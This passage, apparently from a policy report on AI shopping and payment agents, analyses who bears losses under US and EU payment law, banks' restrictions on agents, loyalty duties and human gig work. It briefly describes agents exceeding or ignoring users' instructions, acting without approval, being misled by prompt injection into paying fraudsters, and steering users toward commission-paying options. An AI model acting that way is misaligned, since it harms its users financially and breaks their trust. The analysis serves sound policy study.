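The court reasoned that these programs were deterministic, meaning they always did what their code specified in a given situation. It therefore looked at the state of mind of the person who wrote B2C2's software, from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. The judges considered whether he had set the price of 10 bitcoin knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and meaning to profit from that. They found that he hadn't, and that he had included the price as a fallback for when his program lacked market data. Four of the five judges upheld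 the trades. They also thought that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, which isn't a mistake about the terms of a contract.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test suits trades between machines better in one respect, because it doesn't depend on what a programmer imagined months earlier. But it would make completed trades less certain, because a losing party could more often ask a court to undo them.

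The majority's method is hard to apply to an AI agent. If B2C2 had used one, nobody would have typed in the number 10. The company that trained the model, the firm that deployed it and the trader who instructed it would probably never have thought about the price. An AI agent might, however, leave notes, as Fish and colleagues' pricing agents did. If it wrote "this buyer's system must be broken", a court would have to decide whether the agent's owner knew it too.

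### One $600 purchase, paid for in four ways

If the granola maker owes the shop for the armchair, she may still be able to recover the money through her bank, depending on how the agent paid.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and transfers from consumers' accounts. It limits a customer's loss from an *unauthorized* transfer to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it, and to $500 if she reports it within 60 days. After that, her loss is not limited. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized.

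The outcome of the armchair case depends on the definition of "unauthorized". Under the version in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and she got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom she gave the card or password, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, reads this exclusion as covering agents, so that a customer who hands over her credentials is responsible even if the agent goes beyond what she intended. On that reading, she would bear the whole $600.

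Objecting that an agent isn't a "person" probably wouldn't help her, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits that word to human beings and organizations. If the software is only her tool, she made the transfer herself. If the company behind the agent made it, that company is an organization to which she gave the card. Her arguments are strongest when she never shared the credentials, for example if the agent found a card number saved in her browser, or when a thief got hold of them.

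If the customer paid by credit card, Regulation Z caps her loss from unauthorized use at $50, but it counts a purchase as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the customer may not be able to claim that the purchase was unauthorized either. Regulation Z also lets her dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. If she turns the delivery away, the card issuer has to investigate, and Goodwin expects the shop to bear the loss in practice. If she keeps the chair for a month before deciding she hates it, she has probably accepted it.

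Shops worry that customers will dispute a charge whenever they dislike an agent's choice. Large shops can require by contract that the agent's provider cover these losses, but Goodwin notes that smaller shops are less likely to have the bargaining power. A shop with too many disputed charges can also lose its ability to take cards.

Now suppose the chair is for her company's trade-fair stand, and the agent pays by wire. State law applies here, under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, and it doesn't include the caps on losses that protect consumers. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code that accompanies each payment. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. The exception for outsiders who break in without help from inside the company doesn't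 apply, because her company gave the agent its access. The company bears the loss unless the bank skipped the procedure.

The agent could also pay from a wallet with USDC, a stablecoin. The transfer is final, and it is unsettled whether Regulation E applies. The regulation covers institutions that hold a customer's account or give her the means to make transfers, so a company that runs a wallet for her might qualify. If only she and the agent hold the key, there is no institution to ask for reimbursement. The CFPB proposed extending the regulation to stablecoins in January 2025 but withdrew the proposal a few months later. She bears the loss unless the shop agrees to a refund.

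| Payment | Who probably bears the $600 | Why | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | The granola maker | She gave the agent her card | She had already told the bank to stop the agent, or a thief stole the credentials |
| Credit card | The shop, if she refuses delivery | She can dispute goods she didn't accept | She keeps the chair |
| Business wire | Her company | The bank followed the agreed security procedure | The bank skipped a step |
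| Stablecoin | The granola maker | Nobody can reverse the transfer | The shop sends a refund |

Visa and Mastercard promise that cardholders will not be liable for unauthorized transactions, which is more than the law requires. It is still unclear what counts as unauthorized. An October article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' work, distinguishes an agent that misread its instructions, an agent that a criminal has taken over, and a criminal's agent posing as a customer's. The three can look the same in a bank's records at first. Signed mandates would help tell them apart, but only where shops and banks ask for them.

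The armchair would be less of a problem in the European Union and the United Kingdom. A consumer who buys goods online there can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, even if a software agent placed the order. The right doesn't cover made-to-measure goods or a hotel room for a particular night. If a payment was unauthorized, an EU bank must normally refund it by the next business day, and the customer bears at most €50 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might well argue that giving a password to an AI agent is gross negligence.

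### Banks find agents in their customers' accounts

In autumn 2026 these rules became the subject of a public dispute. Some customers had given Meta's Muse and similar agents the passwords to their bank accounts. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank wouldn't allow outside agents to act inside customers' accounts. Citigroup took the same position three days later. The brokerage Charles Schwab said it was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

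Axios, a news site, reported later that month that banks had found agents taking actions that customers hadn't approved, such as phoning a bank with a complaint. But most agents had followed their users' instructions, as an Axios reporter explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. The banks were mostly responding to the risk of harm. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* points out that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorized transfers or losses.

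Large US banks have rewritten their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do. Under Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, anything an agent does counts as the customer's own authorized act, even if the agent exceeds the authority the customer gave it. The bank doesn't monitor agents or check what they are authorized to do. A customer who withdraws an agent's permission must keep proof and show it on request (Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report). JPMorgan's new agreement, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar clause on authorization. Citigroup's terms hold customers responsible even if a hacker breaks into the AI tool or the tool leaks their passwords. They apply to other companies' agents but not to Citigroup's own (TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*). The retailer Target also treats purchases by agents as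 authorized by the customer (Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026)).

These terms change less than the headlines suggested. Regulation E already leaves most losses with a customer who gave an agent her password. Where it doesn't, a bank can't shift the loss to her by contract, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act invalidates any agreement that waives the rights it gives consumers. Citigroup's clause on hacking is probably the most open to legal challenge. If thieves steal a customer's password from an AI company and empty her account, she has a good argument that the legal caps on her liability still apply, because she never gave them the password.

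Wells Fargo's demand for proof also seems to go beyond Regulation E, which only requires the customer to tell the bank that the agent is no longer authorized. Realtid quotes a consultant, Elaine Duffus, who wonders what happens if a customer can show that she ordered her agent to stop and it carried on anyway. Under the regulation, the agent's later transfers should count as unauthorized only if she told the bank. Even then, the bank can stop them only if it can recognize the agent or change her password. Few customers will know this, so the terms may still discourage them from making claims they would win.

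#### The case for keeping agents out

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argues that risk controls for AI agents aren't developed enough to give the agents access to accounts. It worries most about prompt injection, since a successful attack could let a fraudster empty an account. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* quotes the institute's judgment of the models' resistance to such attacks: "Not nearly good enough."

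A bank can't distinguish an agent that logs in with a customer's password from the customer, so it can't give the agent a lower spending limit or keep a separate record of what the agent did. This also undermines fraud checks that depend on a person being present.

Banks have another reason to keep agents out. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, according to the National Law Review, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. An agent that moved $10,000 of idle cash would raise its owner's yearly interest from $10 to between $330 and $500. One estimate put the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans, so borrowers might pay some of that cost. But a restriction that protects a customer from fraud can also stop her from getting a better rate, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose mattered more.

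#### The case for letting customers decide

The investor David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House's AI czar, wrote that there was "a world of difference" between agents that users authorize and rogue ones. He added that customers who share passwords may break their bank's terms but aren't taking part in a cyberattack. He thinks banks should support user-directed agents, and that read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money, is a reasonable interim step. He gives the example of American Express, where Muse users can connect directly and can limit or withdraw that access (quoted in Blaze Media, 2026).

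JPMorgan and Citigroup already allow read-only access through approved data services, and Sacks agrees with the banks that full access with a user's password needs caution. They still disagree about who should decide when agents may move money. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, says the bank is working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorizes transfers out of an account. Human authorization would make responsibility clearer, but the test of Claude Code's approval requests suggests that people would soon approve payments without reading them.

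In 2024 the CFPB issued an open-banking rule that might have settled this. It required banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties that a customer authorizes. A court blocked enforcement, and the agency is now reconsidering who counts as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for access. Its decision may affect agents more than the banks' terms do.

European law is clearer. Since 2018, EU banks have had to let licensed payment companies start payments from a customer's online account if she consents. If she then reports an unauthorized payment, her bank must refund her first, so she doesn't have to work out whether the bank or the payment company failed. The bank can recover the money from the payment company if that company was at fault. An AI company would need a licence, but a bank couldn't keep a licensed one out just because it was a competitor.

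The US Treasury has not settled on a position. Rebekah Jurata, its nominee for an assistant secretary post, told a Senate committee that the question of who should be responsible for a rogue agent was "incredibly timely" but didn't answer it, saying the technology was still developing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been more definite at a House hearing in September, when he opposed liability exemptions for AI companies and said that AI's creators should be liable for what they build.

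### Suing the company behind the agent

If her bank won't pay, the granola maker might try to recover the money from the agent's provider. Goodwin considers this the least settled part of the law, because the payment rules hardly cover it. The outcome depends on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist.

In Goodwin's example, an agent books flights that meet every condition a traveller set but leave her one hour between them to clear customs and check her bags again. She could argue that a usable ticket was an unspoken condition, and the provider could answer that it followed her instructions exactly. The granola maker has a stronger case over her armchair because the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction, provided that she or the company kept a record of it. Visa now requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify users' instructions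 and keep records, which should make some of these disputes easier to decide.

The provider's terms of service probably limit what it owes her, but perhaps not completely. At a banking industry event in November, a senior New York state enforcement lawyer cautioned that such terms might not fully protect an agent's makers from lawsuits if the agent mishandles users' money, and named product liability as a possible basis for a suit (Hill 2026, reporting for the legal news service Law360). Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without requiring proof of carelessness. It doesn't depend on a contract, so a company can't easily remove it through its terms of service.

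Product liability would be a difficult route in a dispute over a $600 armchair. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Many also apply the *economic loss rule*, which generally bars these claims when a defect costs the buyer money but doesn't injure anyone or damage other property. A lawyer might argue that money missing from a bank account is damaged property. The cost of suing is another obstacle. Most online services require users to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time, and participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims that way. A state enforcement office isn't bound by those arbitration clauses, so its warning carries more weight than the same argument in a single customer's complaint.

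The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover an unwanted purchase by an agent.

### Whose side is the agent on?

An agent can also cost its user money without disobeying her. Suppose she asks for a quiet hotel near a trade fair. One costs $150 a night and pays the agent's provider a commission of $15 a night. A better one costs $120 a night and pays no commission. If the agent books the first for two nights, she overpays by $60 and the provider gains $30, and she will probably never learn that the other hotel existed.

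*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, gives Amazon as a real example of a similar conflict. Amazon's shopping agent can buy from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon gains if customers stay in the app and buy from its advertisers, and it doesn't tell them how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. The brief offers no evidence that the agent steers people, but without disclosure neither users nor critics can check whether it does.

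A human agent would owe her a *duty of loyalty*. An estate agent who takes money from the seller, for example, must normally tell the buyer and get her consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that courts are unlikely to extend this duty to AI companies by themselves. An agency relationship requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions, and the law treats software as an instrument of the person who uses it. They want Congress to place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, since software has no assets and can't pay damages. It would have four parts:

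- The company discloses commissions and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- Its agents don't steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially harm them.
- It uses the data it collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
- It gets her approval before certain high-stakes actions.

They model the duty on the federal law on pension plans, under which a company owes loyalty only while it performs particular functions. They would start with health care and finance, so the armchair and the hotel might fall outside the duty at first. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of June 2026, still a discussion draft, would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and prohibit agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment.

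It's often hard to tell disloyalty from error. An agent that books the $150 hotel may be following its provider's financial interest, or it may prefer whatever appears in the top row, as the models in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop did. An investigator could test this by running the same request with the commission removed and seeing whether the choice changes. A regulator could repeat the test thousands of times, but a traveller has no way to run it. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, since the harm is invisible and each person loses little. They want companies to report agents' serious mistakes to the FTC.

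Providers may object that commissions pay for free agents, and that a strict duty would force them to charge users instead. This is reasonable, but users can't compare a free agent with a paid one unless they know how much the free one costs them in worse purchases. Disclosure would at least give them a number. Loyalty could also hurt banks, because a loyal agent would move a user's idle deposits to the best safe rate it could find, which the user would welcome.

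Industry groups are also writing their own answers. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* announces a white paper by Meta and a coalition for financial standards that applies the law on principals and agents to payments. Meta makes Muse, so it has a direct interest in where the losses fall. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute raised a more basic question in Congress in June. When an agent makes a payment it wasn't authorized to make, she asked, who is the consumer, and to whom does an investment adviser owe its duties? (The exchange is in Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).)

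### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human operator protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes. Elish drew attention to the problem Bainbridge had described. Because of the automation, the pilots had little practice flying by hand, and they had to take over at the worst moment.

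The trading failures described earlier fit her idea only partly. British regulators fined Citigroup for its weak controls, although one trader made the mistake, and the SEC fined Knight Capital rather than the technician who missed a server. Financial regulators require firms to build controls, which makes it harder to pass the whole blame to one person.

A bank customer has less protection. Under the new terms, the bank doesn't check the agent, the provider limits its own liability, and she answers for whatever the agent does. But she chose to use the agent and benefits from it. If banks had to refund every bad purchase, people would have less reason to choose agents carefully, and customers who don't use agents would probably share the cost through fees. So she should bear some responsibility, but not necessarily every loss.

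Economists who study accident law often suggest placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The table applies that idea to payments from an American bank account. The middle column is a judgment about typical cases.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it most cheaply | Who probably pays now |
|---|---|---|
| The user set a $2,000 limit for a $200 errand | The user | The user |
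| The agent ignored an instruction to wait | The agent's provider | The user |
| Text on a web page tricked the agent into paying a fraudster | The agent's provider, and the bank if it could have capped the payment | The user, unless she can show that the fraudster made the transfer |
| Thieves stole her password from the provider | The agent's provider | Her bank, above the legal caps |

The first loss is the only one she can prevent at lower cost than anyone else, yet she probably pays for the first three. In the second and third cases, her position is close to a moral crumple zone. Refunds from her bank wouldn't fully solve this unless the bank could recover the money from the provider, as EU law lets banks do with payment companies. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 caps with giving Americans the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments, and cautious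 people may need a similar guarantee before they will use agents.

If a person is to answer for an agent, she needs to be able to do several things:

- She can set limits that ordinary code enforces, so that a persuasive web page can't change them.
- She can see what the agent did separately from what she did herself, soon enough to act on it.
- She can stop the agent from somewhere its provider doesn't control, such as her bank's app, and get a dated confirmation.
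- She can obtain the agent's records afterward, including her own original instructions.

An agent that logs in with her bank password fails the first two tests, since the bank gives it all her permissions and records its actions as hers. She can stop it by changing the password, but that may also cut off other services she uses. Robinhood's brokerage accounts for AI agents come closer to passing. They keep the agent's money separate, set limits and include a kill switch, but the customer still bears the risk (American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). If she puts $500 in such an account, she knows roughly the most she can lose, so it's easier to justify holding her to the result.

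Employees who supervise their firm's agents need the same abilities but have less bargaining power, because the employer usually chose the software. A purchasing clerk responsible for 40 agents that each make 50 purchases a day couldn't carefully check all 2,000. The firm would normally bear the loss from a bad purchase, but she could lose her job over it. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act will require employers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That duty won't cover purchasing agents, so her employer decides whether she may switch one off without asking her manager.

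## Work that agents still buy from people

A purchasing clerk who watches 40 agents earns a salary because her employer doesn't fully trust them. In markets where software does most of the trading, people can also earn money by doing tasks that need a body or by handling the parts of a deal that depend on knowing the people involved. How long this income lasts depends on whether machines learn to do the same work and whether buyers care whether a person does it.

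### Checking, when doing is cheap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking becomes the scarce input once software can do most tasks cheaply. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means software that can match people at most intellectual work.) Their model compares two costs for every task. The first is the cost to automate it:

cost to automate = *H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))

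*H* is larger for tasks whose success depends on many details that are hard to measure. *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is a firm's private data. The cost falls as any of the last three grows. The second is the cost to verify the result:

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time until a mistake would show up by itself, and *S* is her experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment can take years. An experienced checker can often spot trouble early, but verifying gets more expensive if her wage rises faster than her speed.

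Catalini and colleagues sort tasks by whether each cost is affordable:

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

One view is that early AI products succeeded in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can judge those in seconds. Agents are now moving into longer tasks, which take much longer to judge.

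Suppose the granola maker starts a side business in which agents write food labels for other small brands. An expert must check the allergen statement on each label. She earns $60 an hour and needs 15 minutes for each, so a check costs $15, and she has 1,000 hours a year for the work. Each year the cost of drafting halves, the number of drafts doubles and the expert gets 10% faster. These figures are invented.

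| Year | Cost to draft a label | Labels drafted | Labels she can check | Share checked | Checking as a share of the cost of a checked label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 100% | 79% |
| 2 | $2.00 | 4,000 | 4,400 | 100% | 87% |
| 3 | $1.00 | 8,000 | 4,840 | 61% | 93% |
| 4 | $0.50 | 16,000 | 5,324 | 33% | 96% |
| 5 | $0.25 | 32,000 | 5,856 | 18% | 98% |

By year 5 the agents draft 16 times as many labels as in year 1, but the expert can check only about 1.5 times as many. To sell more checked labels than that, the business has to find more experts. Catalini and colleagues expect experts to become harder to find, because people gain experience by doing the junior work that agents take over. Senior people also weaken their own position when they record what they know and a firm trains software on the records.

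A firm may also decide not to check. If a label for a small market earns the granola maker $10 and costs $12.40 to check, she loses money by checking it. Suppose one unchecked label in a thousand causes a $50,000 allergic reaction, or $50 per label on average. She won't sell the label if she has to pay for that harm, but she profits by selling it unchecked if her customers bear it. Catalini and colleagues call this kind of hidden cost a "Trojan Horse" externality, and they want liability rules that make firms pay for it.

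The prediction that people will do the checking is uncertain. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, software did this job far better than the human testers. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, which is a fair worry when both run on similar models. But in their model, they also count any check that software can perform as ordinary execution, and reserve "verification" for checks that nobody has yet turned into a measurable test. Verification is therefore a human job partly by definition. It is unclear how much of it will remain, and the amount probably differs between allergen labels, which a database can partly check, and judgments about whether an advertisement suits a brand.

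### Hiring a body

Some facts can only be checked by a person on site or on the phone. In February 2026 an automated system called GroundAssist posted at least seven paid tasks on RentAHuman, a marketplace launched that month so that AI agents could hire people. The tasks asked people to phone a public library and send the answers to a web address that passed them back to the software.

On RentAHuman, the requester, who can be a person or an agent, sets the task, place, budget and proof required. People apply, and the requester picks one. According to the site's *Hire humans for any task*, a third party holds the money in escrow until the requester approves the proof. The site claims more than 787,000 worker profiles.

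Independent counts of the work on offer are much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Ninety-nine had come through channels built for software, which people can also use. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no hires. One of the researchers did a task that involved following an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him.

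YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings collected on 31 May, 404 of which the requesters had cancelled. Labels on RentAHuman identified 676 of the requesters as human and 72 as agents or bots. Those labels are unreliable, since in February the site had labelled 300 of 303 listings "human", including most of those submitted through software channels. Still, RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. Two rival sites had one listing between them in May.

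Agents' own demand for human workers looks small, at least on public marketplaces. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post from a software vendor, summarizes an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. The investigation found no completed bookings on any profile in February, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. This account is second-hand, and people have since completed some jobs. Pérez Colomé describes one from October, in which a person was paid $70 to hold a sign in Budapest for two hours. The sign read "An AI hired me for this job", but a Hungarian artist had placed the order to try out the site.

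The median price in February was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid under $10. These are advertised prices, so they don't show what anyone earned. A job in Porto paid €9 to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it. That is €54 an hour for the walking, but a worker who spent 20 minutes travelling each way would have earned €10.80 an hour.

Some workers also have to prove that they did the job. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the listings asked for photographs and 31% for proof of identity. Of the listings labelled as coming from agents or bots, 75% required physical action, compared with 45% of those labelled human. The 72 agent and bot listings came from only 20 requester names, so the difference may reflect a few unusual customers.

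RentAHuman's future may depend on demand for data. The company claims on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, that it is collecting data for AI and robotics companies and working on a laundromat managed by an AI. If its data business grows, RentAHuman will pay people to record physical tasks partly so that robots can learn them, much as software learns from experts' notes.

### If the worker gets hurt

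Suppose an agent pays someone $25 to photograph a shop sign from a ladder, and she falls. She can't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, finds no clear answer to whether her contract is with the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform. RentAHuman's home page explains how a requester approves proof of the work and releases payment, but not who pays for an injury.

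Her position also depends on whether she counts as an employee. In the United States, an injured employee can usually claim on her employer's insurance, while an independent contractor usually can't. Courts have disagreed for years about drivers for ride-hailing apps. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, and an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. JURIST argues that the more exactly software dictates how to do a job, the stronger the case for employment. But a single ten-minute task is a weak basis for claiming employment, however detailed the instructions.

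Other people can get hurt too. An agent could pay one worker to note when a woman leaves home, another to photograph the office she visits and a third to record which car she drives, without any of them knowing that they were helping someone follow her. In the February listings, Mehta and Deshkumar found offers to pay for mass account creation and for impersonating a software engineer in job interviews. They estimate that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. Only the platform sees all the listings, and it could run such rules cheaply. It could also ban or insure tasks that involve ladders, though the worker can see whether a particular ladder is icy.

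### What brokers and recruiters have left to sell

AI agents compete directly with brokers and recruiters. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first where people already hire a human agent, as in real estate, job search and some investments. In these markets mistakes are expensive, there are many possible partners, and comparing them takes effort. One side also often has much more experience than the other, as when someone who buys a house once a decade deals with professionals who do it every week.

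In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Peyman Shahidi told LaMontagne that people use intermediaries because they cost less than the customer's own time, know things the customer doesn't, or have done the same kind of deal many more times. He thinks AI agents fit the same role for the same reasons. Customers in these markets are already used to delegating, and the fees are high enough to make a cheaper substitute attractive.

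This partly conflicts with another of the researchers' predictions, that people will delegate simple choices first, because choosing a house is complex. The two predictions are easier to reconcile if agents first take over parts of the broker's job, such as searching and scheduling, or if they start with sellers, whose wishes are easier to state. Rothschild accepts the prediction for the early stages, when AI agents help with work people already do, but thinks it may not hold once cheap, high-volume trades become common. The x402 payments, which never had a broker, look more like that later stage.

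Shahidi and colleagues expect human effort to shift towards judgment, oversight and relationships, and fees for other work to fall. Suppose an apartment broker charges $3,000 for 40 hours of work, including 30 on searching, scheduling and paperwork. If an AI agent does those 30 hours of work for $50, the broker can charge $750 for the other ten at the same hourly rate, and the client pays $800. The broker could then serve four times as many clients. If the lower price just doubles the number of clients, there will be enough work for only half the brokers.

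In the ten hours that remain, a broker might visit the apartment at night to hear the traffic, or persuade a landlord to accept a tenant with an unusual income. The landlord trusts her because she has dealt with him before and wants to again. A recruiter may also be better than an agent at persuading someone to leave a job she likes. Interviewing seems less likely to remain human work, since Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which job seekers interviewed by AI had better outcomes than those interviewed by people.

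### Restrepo's model of wages

These examples all assume that machines can't do some of the work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo asks what would happen to wages if machines could do all work, given enough computing power. He divides work into *bottleneck* work, which is essential to continued growth, and *accessory* work, which isn't. Producing electricity is probably bottleneck work, and performing in a theatre is probably accessory work.

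In one economic model, machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, because otherwise the limited number of people would hold back growth everywhere else. Until machines can do a particular kind of bottleneck work, wages for it may rise very high. People may keep some accessory work permanently, since growth doesn't depend on it and the computing power may be more useful elsewhere.

In the long run, the value of computing power limits wages in both kinds of work. Suppose 100 units of computing power could do what a worker does in an hour, and each unit could earn 20 cents in its best other use. An employer won't pay her more than $20 an hour, because above that the machines would be cheaper.

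Once machines handle every bottleneck, total output is proportional to computing power plus the computing power that people's work replaces:

output = 20 cents × (computing power + 100 × hours worked)

With 1,000 hours of work and 100,000 units of computing power, output is $40,000 and workers earn half of it. If computing power grows a thousandfold, output rises to about $20 million, but workers still earn $20,000 in total. Wages no longer grow with the economy, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If better software then needs only 50 units to do an hour of human work, the wage limit drops to $10 an hour.

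Under this model, the expert who checks food labels would earn a high wage for a while because checking is a bottleneck. Her wage would fall back to the cost of an automated check once one was good enough. Catalini and colleagues expect that to take much longer because they think some checks will remain hard to measure.

### Paying for a person because she is a person

Restrepo's limit on wages applies only if computing power can reproduce what the worker sells, which it can't do if the buyer wants a person to provide the service. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet people still watch human championships and hardly anyone watches the programs. Catalini and colleagues also expect people to keep earning money from work that buyers value for status or human connection.

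Such work could matter a great deal for wages if demand for it grows with income. Suppose people spend 20% of their income on services they want from a person, and the economy grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. If the 20% share holds, spending on those services grows tenfold, and so does the average pay of the people who provide them. The result depends only on buyers continuing to spend that share, whatever machines can do.

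But the income might go to very few people. Chess fans follow a small number of grandmasters, and a recording lets one singer serve millions. A service that one person must provide to one customer at a time, such as care for an elderly parent, would support far more jobs.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

The best test is a service that a person and a machine can both provide equally well.

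| What to measure | If Restrepo's limit holds | If buyers want a person |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the human version after the machine version arrives | Falls towards the machine's price | Stays well above it |
| Share of spending on human services as incomes rise | Shrinks | Holds steady or grows |
| Pay of people who check agents' work | Falls as automated checks improve | Stays high where customers want a person to sign off |

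Experiments would need to separate demand for a human worker from demand for better work. If customers prefer a human translator's text without knowing who wrote it, better software could remove her advantage. If they can't tell the texts apart but pay more for one when told a person wrote it, they are paying for human authorship. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiments as people got used to machines, since some of the preference may come from unfamiliarity.

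Jobs that survive today are weak evidence for either view. People collect parcels for agents because software can't pick them up, and robots may eventually do the job. Some buyers on RentAHuman pay for social media follows because the platforms try to block bots. These buyers need a human's account but don't care whose it is. The law also reserves some jobs for people, whatever customers prefer.

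Holding a sign comes closer to a fair test, because a wooden post can do it for much less than $35 an hour. The Budapest sign was worth photographing only because a person was holding it. That favours the second view, but it was one job, and part of its appeal was novelty. The evidence would be stronger if ordinary shops paid people to hold signs year after year, even though a post would attract as many customers.

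## Measuring the gains from trade inside an automated market

The Budapest sign-holder's $70 counts as one completed payment, and so does each five-cent data query, whether or not anyone gained from it. A better test of a market run by software is the surplus its trades produce, compared with the most they could have produced.

### Three buyers and three sellers

Economists call this ratio *allocative efficiency*:

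allocative efficiency = realized surplus / largest possible surplus

Suppose three cafés each want one case of granola bars, and three makers can each supply one. The cafés would pay up to $20, $16 and $11. Supplying a case would cost the makers $4, $9 and $14. The cases are identical, so the surplus from a trade is the most the café would pay minus the maker's cost.

The surplus is largest when the $20 and $16 cafés buy from the $4 and $9 makers, which gives ($20 + $16) − ($4 + $9) = $23. The last café should go without, because its case would cost $14 to make and is worth only $11 to it. A single price of $12 produces these trades, since only two cafés will pay that much and only two makers will accept it.

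Each café now has an agent that accepts the first offer below its limit. Each maker asks for $3 more than its cost, so the offers are $7, $12 and $17. The first offer to reach the $20 café happens to be $17, the first to reach the $16 café is $12, and the first to reach the $11 café is $7. All three agents accept.

| | Good matches at $12 | First offers |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 2 | 3 |
| Money spent | $24 | $36 |
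| Cafés' surplus | $12 | $11 |
| Makers' surplus | $11 | $9 |
| Total surplus | $23 | $20 |
| Allocative efficiency | 100% | 87% |

Trades and spending both rise by half, but the gains from trade shrink. The one extra case cost $14 to make, while the café that benefited from it values a case at only $11. Nobody has an obvious reason to complain, because every café and maker came out ahead on its own trade.

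Haggling only moves money between a café and a maker. The price gaps between strong and weak agents in Project Deal were mostly transfers of this kind, so allocative efficiency doesn't measure them.

Markets also lose surplus when worthwhile trades don't happen. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) put AI agents into a simulated market where the efficient number of trades was three per period, and changed only the trading rules.

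| Trading rules | Allocative efficiency | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|
| Call market (everyone submits offers, then all trades happen at once) | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction (buyers and sellers post and accept offers at any time) | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post fixed prices | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post fixed prices | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Pairs bargain | 56.4% | 1.91 |

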